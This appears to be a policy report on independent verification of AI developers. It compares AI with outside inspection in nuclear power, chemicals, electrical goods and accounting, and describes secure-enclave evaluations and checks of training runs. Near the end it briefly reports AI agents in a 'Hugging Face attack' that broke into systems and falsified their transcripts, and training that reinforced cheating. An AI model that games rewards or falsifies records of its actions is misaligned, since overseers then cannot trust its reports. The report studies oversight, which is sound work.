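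Honest reports also led to cleaner plants because the regulator punished the worst polluters. The White House Accord has no penalty for ignoring an auditor, so more honest audits under it might have much less effect.

### How people react to silence

The unraveling argument depends on people assuming the worst about whatever others withhold. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this reasoning with a laboratory game in which a sender chooses whether to disclose private information to a receiver, who then acts on what she knows or suspects.

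Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld. Senders seem to have understood this. Their beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly related to how much they withheld, so withholding bad news was a sensible response to receivers' trust.

Unraveling can stop early if people trust silence slightly too much, as in the earlier example, where half the audience did not penalise it. Jin and colleagues found that receivers trusted silence too much when they did not get repeated feedback. Customers often get such feedback about ordinary faults, because they soon notice when a model makes mistakes in their work. They get almost none about catastrophic risk, since a dangerous model may cause no catastrophe for years. Customers may therefore learn to distrust a developer's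 silence about reliability long before its silence about catastrophic risk.

### What experts and auditors report

Experts had endorsed outside audits well before developers agreed to embedded evaluators. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, a survey published in May 2023, reported that 50 of 51 respondents agreed with third-party audits of models, 43 of them strongly. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Support for third-party audits of a company's governance was weaker. Of the 37 people who answered, 32 agreed, but only 17 strongly. The survey covered experts' views on what developers should do, so it doesn't show what any developer was willing to do.

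People who carry out or study evaluations describe more practical obstacles. *Audit Cards* (2025) reports interviews with ten experts, including people who design evaluations and write the reports. One said that reports often omit how evaluators were selected and trained, partly because the writers lack time or think the technical details are enough. The interviews suggested that auditors use evaluation reports more than policymakers do. Ten interviews cannot show how common these problems are, but readers have a harder time telling a strict evaluator from a lenient one when these details are missing.

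Some obstacles to evaluation arise without ill will from the developer. Brundage and colleagues list low limits on how fast evaluators can query a model, software faults that appear only after hours of testing, and updates during an evaluation that invalidate earlier results. When demand is high, providers may also switch to a weaker version of a model without telling the evaluator, who might then report that the model cannot do something the full version can.

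*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites earlier studies that found auditors lack shared standards, tools and protections, and that outside researchers who probe models risk losing access or receiving legal threats. Researchers who have no contract with a developer are free from its editorial control, but they may also have the least protection if it objects.

It is less clear which obstacle matters most inside companies. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) includes an interview guide with a question about what stops organisations from reporting more evaluations. The suggested answers are time, legal risk, lack of resources, and damage to their reputation or standing with investors. All are plausible, but staff may find it easier to tell an interviewer that they lacked time than that their employer feared a bad result. Fear of a bad result is closer to the concern in the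 employees' letter of 2024.

### What the public supports

A Quinnipiac University poll reported at the start of October 2026 found that most Americans favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety benchmarks, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Elbalad News' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reported that 86% favoured the requirement even if it slowed development. Mentioning slower development makes the result more informative than a question about safety alone. But meeting an independent benchmark does not necessarily involve an independent check, because a company could test itself against a standard that somebody else wrote.

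The same poll found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. 30% wanted AI development paused, and 47% wanted it slowed, so that people could assess the safety of powerful systems. Still, 69% said it was important for the United States to keep competing with China on AI.

A four-day online Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults, which ended on 20 September, found less support for slowing down than the Quinnipiac poll did. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, while the rest were unsure or did not answer. The Quinnipiac options gave safety assessment as the reason for slowing down, which may explain part of the difference. The two polls were closer on priorities. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% put safe and responsible development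 ahead of staying in front of other countries, while 81% in the Quinnipiac poll put safety ahead of leading the race to innovate.

Americans also seem willing to give the government a role. Most Reuters/Ipsos respondents wanted federal officials to play a major part in setting safety standards. In July, *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test. None of these results shows whether people would prefer a state inspector to a private evaluator or how much they would let a developer redact, which are the terms developers and evaluators disagree on most.

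### What people pay for

Poll respondents can support independent checks without paying for them. Prices would be better evidence of demand. Researchers could test whether business customers pay more for a model that an outsider has checked, whether investors value its developer more highly, or whether insurers charge that developer less. They would have to compare otherwise similar systems, because a developer that can afford thorough checks may also have a better product.

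One record of actual spending comes from a group that audits AI systems in the Global South. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) found material problems in every system the group examined, including biases and data protection gaps that the institutions using the systems had missed. Yet no law or funding rule required any of these audits, and each took place because a development bank, a development agency or a UN programme chose to pay for it. The group says its audits are inexpensive, so cost does not explain why they are rare. It has an interest in saying so, and it did not audit frontier developers, but its experience suggests that useful findings alone do not create steady demand.

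Frontier AI has a similar gap between support and practice. Nearly every expert in the 2023 survey endorsed third-party audits, but *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) concluded that independent evaluation still relied on the goodwill of a small group of companies.

There was some demand for honest audits in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues cite their own separate work, which found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. This fits the idea that a firm may gain from a strict auditor if its audience knows the auditor is strict. But most of the market worked differently. The repeat readings showed more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. According to the unraveling argument, those plants should have wanted accurate audits to set themselves apart. Duflo and colleagues suggest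 that it was cheaper for auditors to report that a plant narrowly complied than to measure and document a very low reading.

The regulator in Gujarat was as sceptical as the theory requires, since it considered the audit reports useless for enforcement. But it distrusted honest and purchased reports alike, so a clean plant probably gained little from an accurate one. The receivers in the laboratory made the opposite mistake by trusting silence too much. Unraveling can fail in either case. So unless the 74% of Americans who distrust AI companies' leaders can tell which developers have passed a serious check, they will put little pressure on a developer to accept one.

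## How other industries came to accept outside inspection

Public distrust has so far done AI developers little harm, but in some older industries it hurt firms enough to change how much inspection they would accept. American nuclear operators and chemical companies agreed to more inspection after disasters, and Congress imposed it on accounting firms. Insurers started the inspection of electrical goods because they wanted to pay for fewer fires.

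| Industry | What firms resisted | What changed the position | Who paid | Who saw the results | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Publication of findings | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Operators, through dues | The operator, one insurer, and federal inspectors who could read but not copy them | Large gains, though the share due to peer review is unknown |
| Chemicals | Checks by anyone outside the industry | Bhopal, 1984, then criticism of the industry's own programme | Member companies | At first, only the trade association | Fewer accidents early on; no clear gain on pollution; no measurable effect from certification |
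| Electrical goods | Unclear | Insurers' losses from fires | Insurers, later manufacturers | Insurers, and buyers through a safety mark | Probably safer goods, but no good measurement |
| Company accounts | Outside inspection of auditors | Enron and WorldCom, 2001–2002 | Audited companies; a levy on listed companies pays for inspecting the auditors | Investors see the auditor's opinion and part of each inspection report | Inspectors find many poor audits that might have gone unnoticed |

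### Nuclear power

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, but the accident hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) cites research that found that the market value of electric utilities as a group fell, and notes that regulators had not approved a new American nuclear plant since the accident. An operator could run its own reactors perfectly and still lose its business because of another operator's mistake. "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee," said the founding chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the operators set up in 1979.

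INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes how INPO evaluates nuclear plants. INPO and the operators write performance objectives that often go beyond the legal minimum. A team that includes staff from other operators visits each plant, compares the plant's work with the objectives, and gives the operator a written report and a numerical score. INPO then checks that the plant has fixed the problems. If an operator does not respond, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the operator's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the operator's membership. By 2007 it had never done so, but a suspended operator would have found it harder to get insurance.

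INPO was not independent of the companies it evaluated if judged only by its ownership and funding. Its 2007 budget was $81.6 million, about $3 million for each of its 27 members, and most of it came from dues. About a third of its technical staff were on loan from the industry, and its board consisted of utility executives.

Two outsiders also read the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' reports. One was Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that covers operators' own losses from plant damage and the cost of replacing the plants' electricity. The insurers that covered harm to the public did not receive the reports, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

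The other was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which also does its own inspections. Its resident inspectors had to read INPO's reports but could not copy them or use them as a basis for regulatory action. INPO could also go to the NRC directly, and King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that it had twice shown its own assessment to the NRC. The NRC followed up with inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

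INPO told GAO that publishing its evaluations would make plant operators defensive and less candid, and would tempt them to aim for the legal minimum. But in about 12 cases over two years, NRC staff decided not to issue a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the operators privately. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless. OpenAI's monitoring pilot similarly let evaluators see a lot while the public learned little. However, no federal official had a standing right to read the pilot's full report or the power to shut OpenAI down.

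Nuclear plants became much more reliable. By INPO's figures, in the early 1980s the typical plant ran at 63% of its capacity and had six automatic shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant ran above 91% of capacity and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Radiation doses and industrial accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

The reasons for INPO's success are less clear. Claims Journal (2010) attributed it to harsh private reviews and the involvement of chief executives, rather than to federal authority, fines or public embarrassment. Utility executives have an obvious reason to prefer that explanation. The scholar Joseph Rees, whose research King and Lenox summarise, also thought INPO highly successful but called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The shutdown supports Rees, because an operator that ignored its peers knew they could turn to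 the NRC, which had legal power over its plant.

Neither government inspection nor industry peer evaluation was reliable on its own. In 1984, inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed management controls at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and missed the potential for the extensive equipment failures that later disabled its feedwater system. The NRC had recommended an extra pump in 1979 but gave the operator time to study alternatives, and the pump had not been installed when the failures occurred. After the failures, the NRC began inspecting safety equipment in depth as well as the management systems around it. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had been running peer evaluations for two decades when, in 2002, it reported on serious damage to the top of the same plant's reactor vessel and blamed shortfalls in safety culture.

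### Chemicals

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main trade association responded with Responsible Care, a code on pollution, safety and emergency planning that every member had to adopt.

The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on how much a company could pollute. Members set their own targets, assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the code. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The AI laws in Illinois and New York have a similar weakness, because developers write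 the safety frameworks they must follow.

King and Lenox tested whether members improved faster than other chemical companies. They used legally required reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 American plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with the amount they expected from its size and line of business.

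Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. This result was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, a method that estimates the effect of membership only from firms that joined or left during the period. It is therefore safer to conclude only that membership did not speed up improvement. Over the same years, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so the association could have cited real progress among its members that the programme had not caused.

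Later research found that the programme increased pollution but reduced accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that the programme raised toxicity-weighted pollution from members' plants by 15.9% relative to comparable plants between 1988 and 2001. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. The estimate from a second statistical method was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

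Self-interest may explain the difference. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, suggest that plants may follow safety rules without certification because it is in their interest. If so, voluntary programmes work best where the public least needs them, because companies there already have a reason to prevent harm.

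Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major industry crisis, and less after the programme began. An industry can therefore benefit from being trusted before it has done much to earn that trust.

The chemical industry was slow to accept outside checks. In 1992, campaigners telephoned 192 plants to ask about policies that members had promised to make public, and 58% responded. The association introduced reviews by other chemical companies in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated their test in 1998, only a quarter of plants were able and willing to give the information. By 2002, the programme was losing outside support, and some companies were distancing themselves from it. The association then voted to require certification by outside auditors from 2005.

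Research may have helped persuade the industry to accept outside verification. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a vice-president of the programme answered King and Lenox's criticism partly by pointing to a new security programme with third-party verification. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King later claimed that his work with Lenox played a direct role in the reform.

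Two later studies found no measurable effect from certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared members with other companies across 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants. The 2014 paper had cited an early draft of the 2019 study as evidence that certification reduced pollution, but that result does not appear in the published article.

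These studies cannot rule out a small benefit. By 2002, American regulation had also caught up with the programme's requirements, so certification had less to add. But the auditors certified management practices, and a company can have excellent procedures for tracking emissions without reducing them. The Illinois audits of AI developers could do little for safety for the same reason.

The chemical industry still promotes its audits. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports nearly 1,200 member facilities under third-party audit and a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. Because these figures cover only members, they cannot show whether the audits contributed to the fall.

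### Electrical goods

When bad wiring burned down a building in the 1890s, the fire insurer paid. In 1894, insurers backed a testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). They needed to know which products were dangerous, and a falsely reassuring test would have cost them money. Once insurers favoured products that had passed, manufacturers presumably had a reason to submit theirs.

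Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests, just as Gujarat's factories paid their auditors. AI Frontiers argues that the tests are still rigorous because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might burn. They want a reliable safety mark, so a manufacturer gains little from a lenient laboratory. This explanation is plausible but unproven. AI Frontiers uses the history to argue for compulsory AI insurance, and gives no figures on whether fires fell or how testing changed when manufacturers began to pay.

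Electrical goods are also easy to retest, because a retailer, regulator or journalist can buy the same toaster and repeat the test. A laboratory that passes dangerous products therefore risks exposure even if no insurer backs it. Outsiders can retest a released AI model in a similar way, but they cannot retest the developer's internal monitoring because they cannot buy a copy of it.

Inspection paid for by the seller worked less well in credit rating. Companies that issued securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and AI Frontiers notes that competition pushed the agencies towards leniency before the 2008 financial crisis. Investors could not easily test complicated securities themselves, and they bore the losses.

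The growth of testing laboratories answers one objection to compulsory AI audits, that there are too few competent auditors. Brundage and colleagues report that UL's mark now appears on 22 billion products a year, and they conclude that enough demand can eventually create the testers needed. They add that it has often taken a legal requirement to get every manufacturer to take part in testing.

### Company accounts

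American law has required most listed companies to publish audited accounts since the 1930s. The company pays the auditor, although the audit exists mainly for investors. Before 2002, accounting firms checked one another's work under a scheme run by their own profession. In 2000, the federal securities regulator proposed limits on the consulting that auditors sold to the companies they audited. Large firms lobbied against the proposal and got a weaker rule.

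The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after using partnerships to hide debts and inflate profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit.

Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, and its reputation was worth far more than the fees it earned from Enron. It still lost that reputation and collapsed within a year. The partners who handle a big client may have their own reasons to keep that client happy, even when doing so puts the whole firm's reputation at risk. AI evaluators could have the same problem, so having a small number of well-known ones may not protect against lax work.

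In June 2002, WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted to an even larger accounting fraud. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the next month. The Act left companies paying their auditors but changed much of what surrounded the payment:

1. A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers who prepare the accounts, hires and oversees the auditor.
2. Auditors may not sell many kinds of consulting to companies they audit.
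3. A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects the auditors. It visits the largest firms every year and others at least every three years, re-examines a selection of their audits, and can fine a firm or bar it from the work.

Listed companies pay most of the levy that funds the Board, so the Board does not depend on money from the firms it inspects. It publishes the faults it finds in particular audits without naming the clients. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's general quality control secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

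The Board's inspectors still find serious deficiencies in many of the audits they examine, though their findings overstate how common bad audits are because they tend to pick risky ones. The findings do show that independent directors and a ban on consulting were not enough to make client-paid auditors careful every time, and that inspectors now catch careless audits.

The White House Accord copies part of this system. It gives each AI company a board committee to receive the auditor's findings, but nobody inspects the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an AI equivalent of the Oversight Board, which would use government-approved standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal official would license the verifiers, which is closer to that proposal than anything in the Accord.

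### How well the comparison fits AI

AI has about as few leading firms as nuclear power has operators, and one developer's accident can create trouble for all of them. The breach at Hugging Face involved OpenAI's models, yet six companies signed the Accord ten weeks later. But nuclear operators faced limited economic competition when they founded INPO, so they could lend it engineers without helping a rival. An AI developer that let a competitor's staff study its training methods could lose its lead. AI companies can therefore copy the pressure that chief executives put on each other through INPO more easily than they can copy its use of peers as inspectors.

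The speed of AI development is a bigger difficulty. INPO visited a nuclear plant about every 17 months, and the chemical industry's Responsible Care certificates last three years. These intervals suit those industries' plants, which change slowly. An AI developer may replace its leading model several times between such visits and change its safeguards even more often, so the public could learn little about a new model from a sound finding about the previous one.

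AI also lacks an agreed measure of the harm that inspection is meant to prevent. INPO could count shutdowns and radiation doses. King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care was failing, but only because they had the emissions data that federal law made factories report. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. New York's incident reports may eventually provide some comparable data for AI. Without such data, an AI programme could be as weak as Responsible Care for years without anyone being able to prove it.

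A reactor accident destroys an expensive plant, so the operator loses heavily even if nobody outside the plant is hurt. But when an AI model breaks into another company's systems, much of the damage falls on outsiders, as it does with pollution. The chemical-industry studies give little reason to expect voluntary programmes to control harm to outsiders, even with certification.

Financial audit is the most encouraging precedent for protecting secrets during inspection. Accounting firms have long read the confidential records of competing companies and published only an opinion. Even chemical companies have let in foreign weapons inspectors, so AI developers cannot reasonably claim that no outsider could be trusted with their files. But an accountant can usually explain a misstated profit without revealing to competitors how the product is made, whereas the evidence for an AI safety claim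 often includes trade secrets.

### Histories chosen after the fact

People remember these four industries because they ended up with inspection. Industries where an accident caused outrage, firms promised to do better and nothing followed are less well known. Nash observes that American trade associations adopted environmental codes only in industries that the public and government saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. Distrust therefore looks necessary for reform, but not sufficient.

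The scale of a disaster is a poor predictor of whether an industry will accept outside inspection. Three Mile Island killed nobody, but it led to regular inspection of every nuclear plant, with a regulator ready to step in. American chemical companies went on assessing themselves for more than a decade after Bhopal, which killed thousands. The nuclear operators were fewer and had more to fear from the government, which probably mattered more than the number of victims.

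The lesson from an industry's history can also depend on where the account ends. In 2017, aviation would have been an excellent model for AI, since commercial flying had an exceptional safety record and many layers of checks. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 then killed 346 people. Brundage and colleagues report that the US aviation regulator had let Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. Boeing employees did this work on the regulator's behalf, and in an internal survey 39% of them reported undue pressure from management.

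A better test would start with a list of serious accidents in many industries and trace what followed each one, whether or not it led to inspection. Researchers could then estimate how often pressure leads to outside checks, and whether a strong regulator or a shared reputation makes that more likely. The four histories can suggest which conditions to look for, but we cannot estimate from them how likely an incident like the Hugging Face breach is to lead to lasting inspection.

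## Trials of checking AI systems without revealing secrets

Engineers have tried to protect trade secrets during inspections by using hardware and cryptography that let a checker test material without seeing it. In 2020, OpenAI announced a report that recommended ten mechanisms for making developers' claims checkable, including secure hardware and precise measurement of computing use. OpenAI said it would look to adopt several of them. The first reported trial of such a check on a company's own confidential model took place at Google in 2026.

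### How a secure-enclave evaluation works

When an outsider tests a proprietary model, one side usually takes a risk. If the evaluator sends test questions through the developer's interface, the developer could record them and train later models on them, perhaps by accident. Handing over the model's weights would let the evaluator keep the questions secret, but the developer would risk exposing its most valuable secret. Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator got a readable copy of a frontier model's weights in order to keep a test secret (*Double Blind Evals*, 2026).

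A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. Trask and colleagues use one as follows:

1. One party starts the enclave, usually on a rented cloud computer. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. The chip produces an attestation, which here means a cryptographic proof that particular code is running on particular hardware, not a company's formal statement. The chip computes a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Each side checks the fingerprint against the software it agreed to.
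3. The developer uploads the encrypted model and the code that runs it. The evaluator uploads her encrypted tests and any scoring code.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret parts, provided a program confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list. Multiplying two tables of numbers could be on the list, but opening a network connection could not.
5. When both sides have approved, the enclave runs the tests, releases the result to whoever they agreed should get it, and shuts down.

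### What each side still has to trust

Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer. If the manufacturer's keys leak, anyone who has them can forge an attestation. The chip's lowest layers of software are also closed, so outsiders cannot rebuild and inspect them. Trask and colleagues consider this tolerable because those layers are identical for every customer, so an operator cannot alter them to target one victim.

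Reading what is inside an enclave would normally require the manufacturer and the company running the computer to collude, but someone who can physically reach the machine may not need the manufacturer's help. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks, made public in 2025, that extract secrets from an enclave through a device fitted between the computer's memory modules and their slots. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), enclave designers have tended to favour speed over resistance to physical attack. Guarded data centres make such attacks harder for intruders, but they do not protect the evaluator from the data centre's owner, which may be the developer she is checking.

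An attestation also identifies only the model inside the enclave, so a developer could submit a safer model than the one it sells or uses internally. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the enclave publish a signed record after the test, tying the result to the model's hash. The developer would then serve customers from another enclave that runs only a model with that hash. Each customer could check that the answers come from the audited model.

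Some of the technology for these checks is already on sale. Microsoft's Azure cloud runs a language model service inside an enclave and publishes which versions of the model, software and standing instructions it has approved, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). A similar record might have helped the UK AI Security Institute, which could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards. But it would have covered only safeguards that run inside the enclave, not the staff who review suspicious accounts.

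### The pilots

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for such evaluations, ran an early trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the small public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret tests, so neither side had a secret at stake. The procedure worked and, with everyone on one call, took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the computation.

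Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype at the University of Cambridge with Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Their enclaves, on Amazon's cloud, could not use the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run AI models. The enclaves also had little memory, so the researchers compressed the model to 4 bits per parameter. Processing 100,000 tokens in an enclave cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost with the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. The enclave processed 1.84 tokens a second and the GPU 202, so a test of a million tokens would take more than six days on one enclave and less than an hour and a half on the GPU.

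Compression also affected the auditors' results. The compressed model in the enclave scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while the original scored 58.9%. An auditor could therefore report the compressed model's behaviour accurately and still be wrong about the original.

Newer hardware has removed most of this slowdown. Trask and colleagues cite Nvidia measurements of less than 5% on its H100 GPU. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. Frontier models need many GPUs at once, so the connections between GPUs must be protected too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that Nvidia's next generation, which also encrypts these connections, runs at almost normal speed after tuning.

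In the summer of 2026, Google put Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest model in a family it had released a year earlier, into an enclave on its own cloud for a trial that used a single H100. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit led by Miles Brundage, tested the model with prompts that no model had processed before. The prompts, from the reserve of the industry consortium MLCommons's AILuminate safety benchmark, covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts on content harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

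Trask and colleagues, who include staff of Google, OpenMined and AVERI, admit three departures from the design:

- Rewriting the software that runs Gemini to use only open-source components was too much work, so AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code or confirm that the hidden parts used only approved functions. AVERI knew this and went ahead.
- Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and confirm that they got the same fingerprint, because each build uses private signing keys.
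- Google's own services signed and checked the attestation.

Google was the developer, the cloud provider and part of the verification process. AVERI was much better protected than if it had typed its prompts into Google's ordinary interface, but it still had to trust Google more than the design is meant to require.

AVERI graded the answers and gave Google a confidential report, but nobody published a score, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The public therefore did not learn how safe the model was. AVERI took no payment for the work, although it accepts free use of models from Google DeepMind and other developers.

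### Which reasons for refusing become weaker

The pilot mainly protected the evaluator's secrets. Google could have kept its weights private by letting AVERI test the model through an interface, which is how most outside evaluators work. Google gained a more believable result, because nobody could say that Gemini had trained on the questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) gives this as Google's main reason for the work. In the disclosure models, a safe developer benefits more from a more believable check, but Google did not get this benefit because it published no result.

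Governments may benefit more, because an official who tests whether a model can help build a weapon may be unable to show the developer her questions without revealing what the government knows. Isaac and colleagues name government tests and cybersecurity as cases where the method matters most. In March 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed a research agreement with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) gives national security as one reason a test might have to stay secret. The planned research has not yet produced results.

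Enclaves could reduce a developer's risk most when evaluators need model internals, agents' logs and monitoring records, which they now get the least access to. An evaluator could run a search program on a million logs inside an enclave and take out only the number of matches and a few agreed excerpts. The pilots tested only models' answers to prompts. Secrecy is now a weak reason for a developer to refuse a confidential test of a small model. It may still be a real obstacle to giving evaluators access to logs, though METR has already read such records at Anthropic and OpenAI under contract.

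Enclaves do little to address the other reasons for refusing verification. A poor score is just as embarrassing when the test runs in an enclave, and a court could still demand the report. The procedure also takes more staff time than an ordinary test. Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main obstacles, ahead of computing costs.

### Checking how a developer trained a model

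Some safety claims concern a model's training, such as what data or how much computing power the developer used. A checker could repeat the training and see whether the same model results, but Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. A checker can instead repeat a random sample of the training.

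The developer divides the training run into segments and saves a checkpoint at the end of each. It then hashes every checkpoint and repeatedly hashes the results together in pairs until one hash remains. Publishing this hash commits the developer to the whole record without revealing any of it. If the developer later hands over one of 10,000 checkpoints, about 14 additional hashes are enough to prove that it belonged to the original record.

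The checker chooses segments only after the developer has committed. *OVIG* (2026) notes that this stops the developer from changing a record once it knows which ones the checker will open. *SciCheck* (2026) bases the random choice on a number that does not exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next entry in a public ledger. The checker loads the checkpoint at the start of a chosen segment, trains on the recorded data, and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end. The two will not match exactly, because rounding differs slightly from run to run, so the checker checks whether the gap is tiny compared with how much the model changed during the segment.

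Suppose a run has 10,000 segments and 1% of them are false. Each random check has a 99% chance of missing the false ones, so 300 checks all miss with a probability of about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%. The checker therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment, and has to repeat only 3% of the training. The method works much less well when the developer has changed only a little:

| False segments out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
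|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

Even a 3% sample is expensive for frontier models. For a $500 million training run, it would cost about $15 million, several times what Brundage and colleagues estimate for a year of high-assurance auditing.

Choi and colleagues add a test that takes less computation and that a checker can apply to every segment. A language model temporarily memorizes data it has just seen, so it should do unusually well on a segment's data at the next checkpoint. If it doesn't, the developer may have invented the checkpoint or left out some of the data. The tests worked in experiments on GPT-2 and other small models, and added as little as 1.3% to the computation used for training.

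Cheats have defeated earlier methods of this kind. For example, a developer can choose a starting point close to the finished model, or design data that steer training towards it. Choi and colleagues block the known tricks by making the developer fix the random starting point and the order of the data in advance. They do not claim that their methods are provably secure, and they expect a checker to miss changes that affect only a few pieces of data.

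Rerunning samples of a training run does not by itself keep secrets, because the checker sees the data, code and weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that the checker work in a data centre that both sides trust. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes running a program beside the training process that keeps a signed record and replays occasional steps, so that outsiders can check the record without learning the training technique. In a test on a model with 2 billion parameters, hundreds of times smaller than frontier models, this made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. The practical version assumes that the developer cannot forge or tamper with a disguised program running on its own computers, but a well-funded developer might manage to do so.

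### Why an accurate training record is not proof of safety

A checker who finds no mismatch has good evidence that the developer trained the model as recorded. This doesn't show that the model is safe, because nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour from its data and code. MINT Research relays OpenAI's account that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face attack, and that the training then reinforced it. A rerun of any segment would presumably have matched the record, since OpenAI had trained the model that way.

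The record would still be useful to an evaluator who wants to know whether training encouraged subversion. She needs to see the rewards the developer actually used, and if the record is verified, the developer can't show her different ones. She then has to judge what the model learned from those rewards.

Reinforcement learning is probably harder to verify than the language-model training in these trials. The model learns partly from its own actions in software environments, which may respond differently when the checker repeats the training. The checker could use saved transcripts of the original run, but would then have to trust them, and some agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified their transcripts.

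### Zero-knowledge proofs

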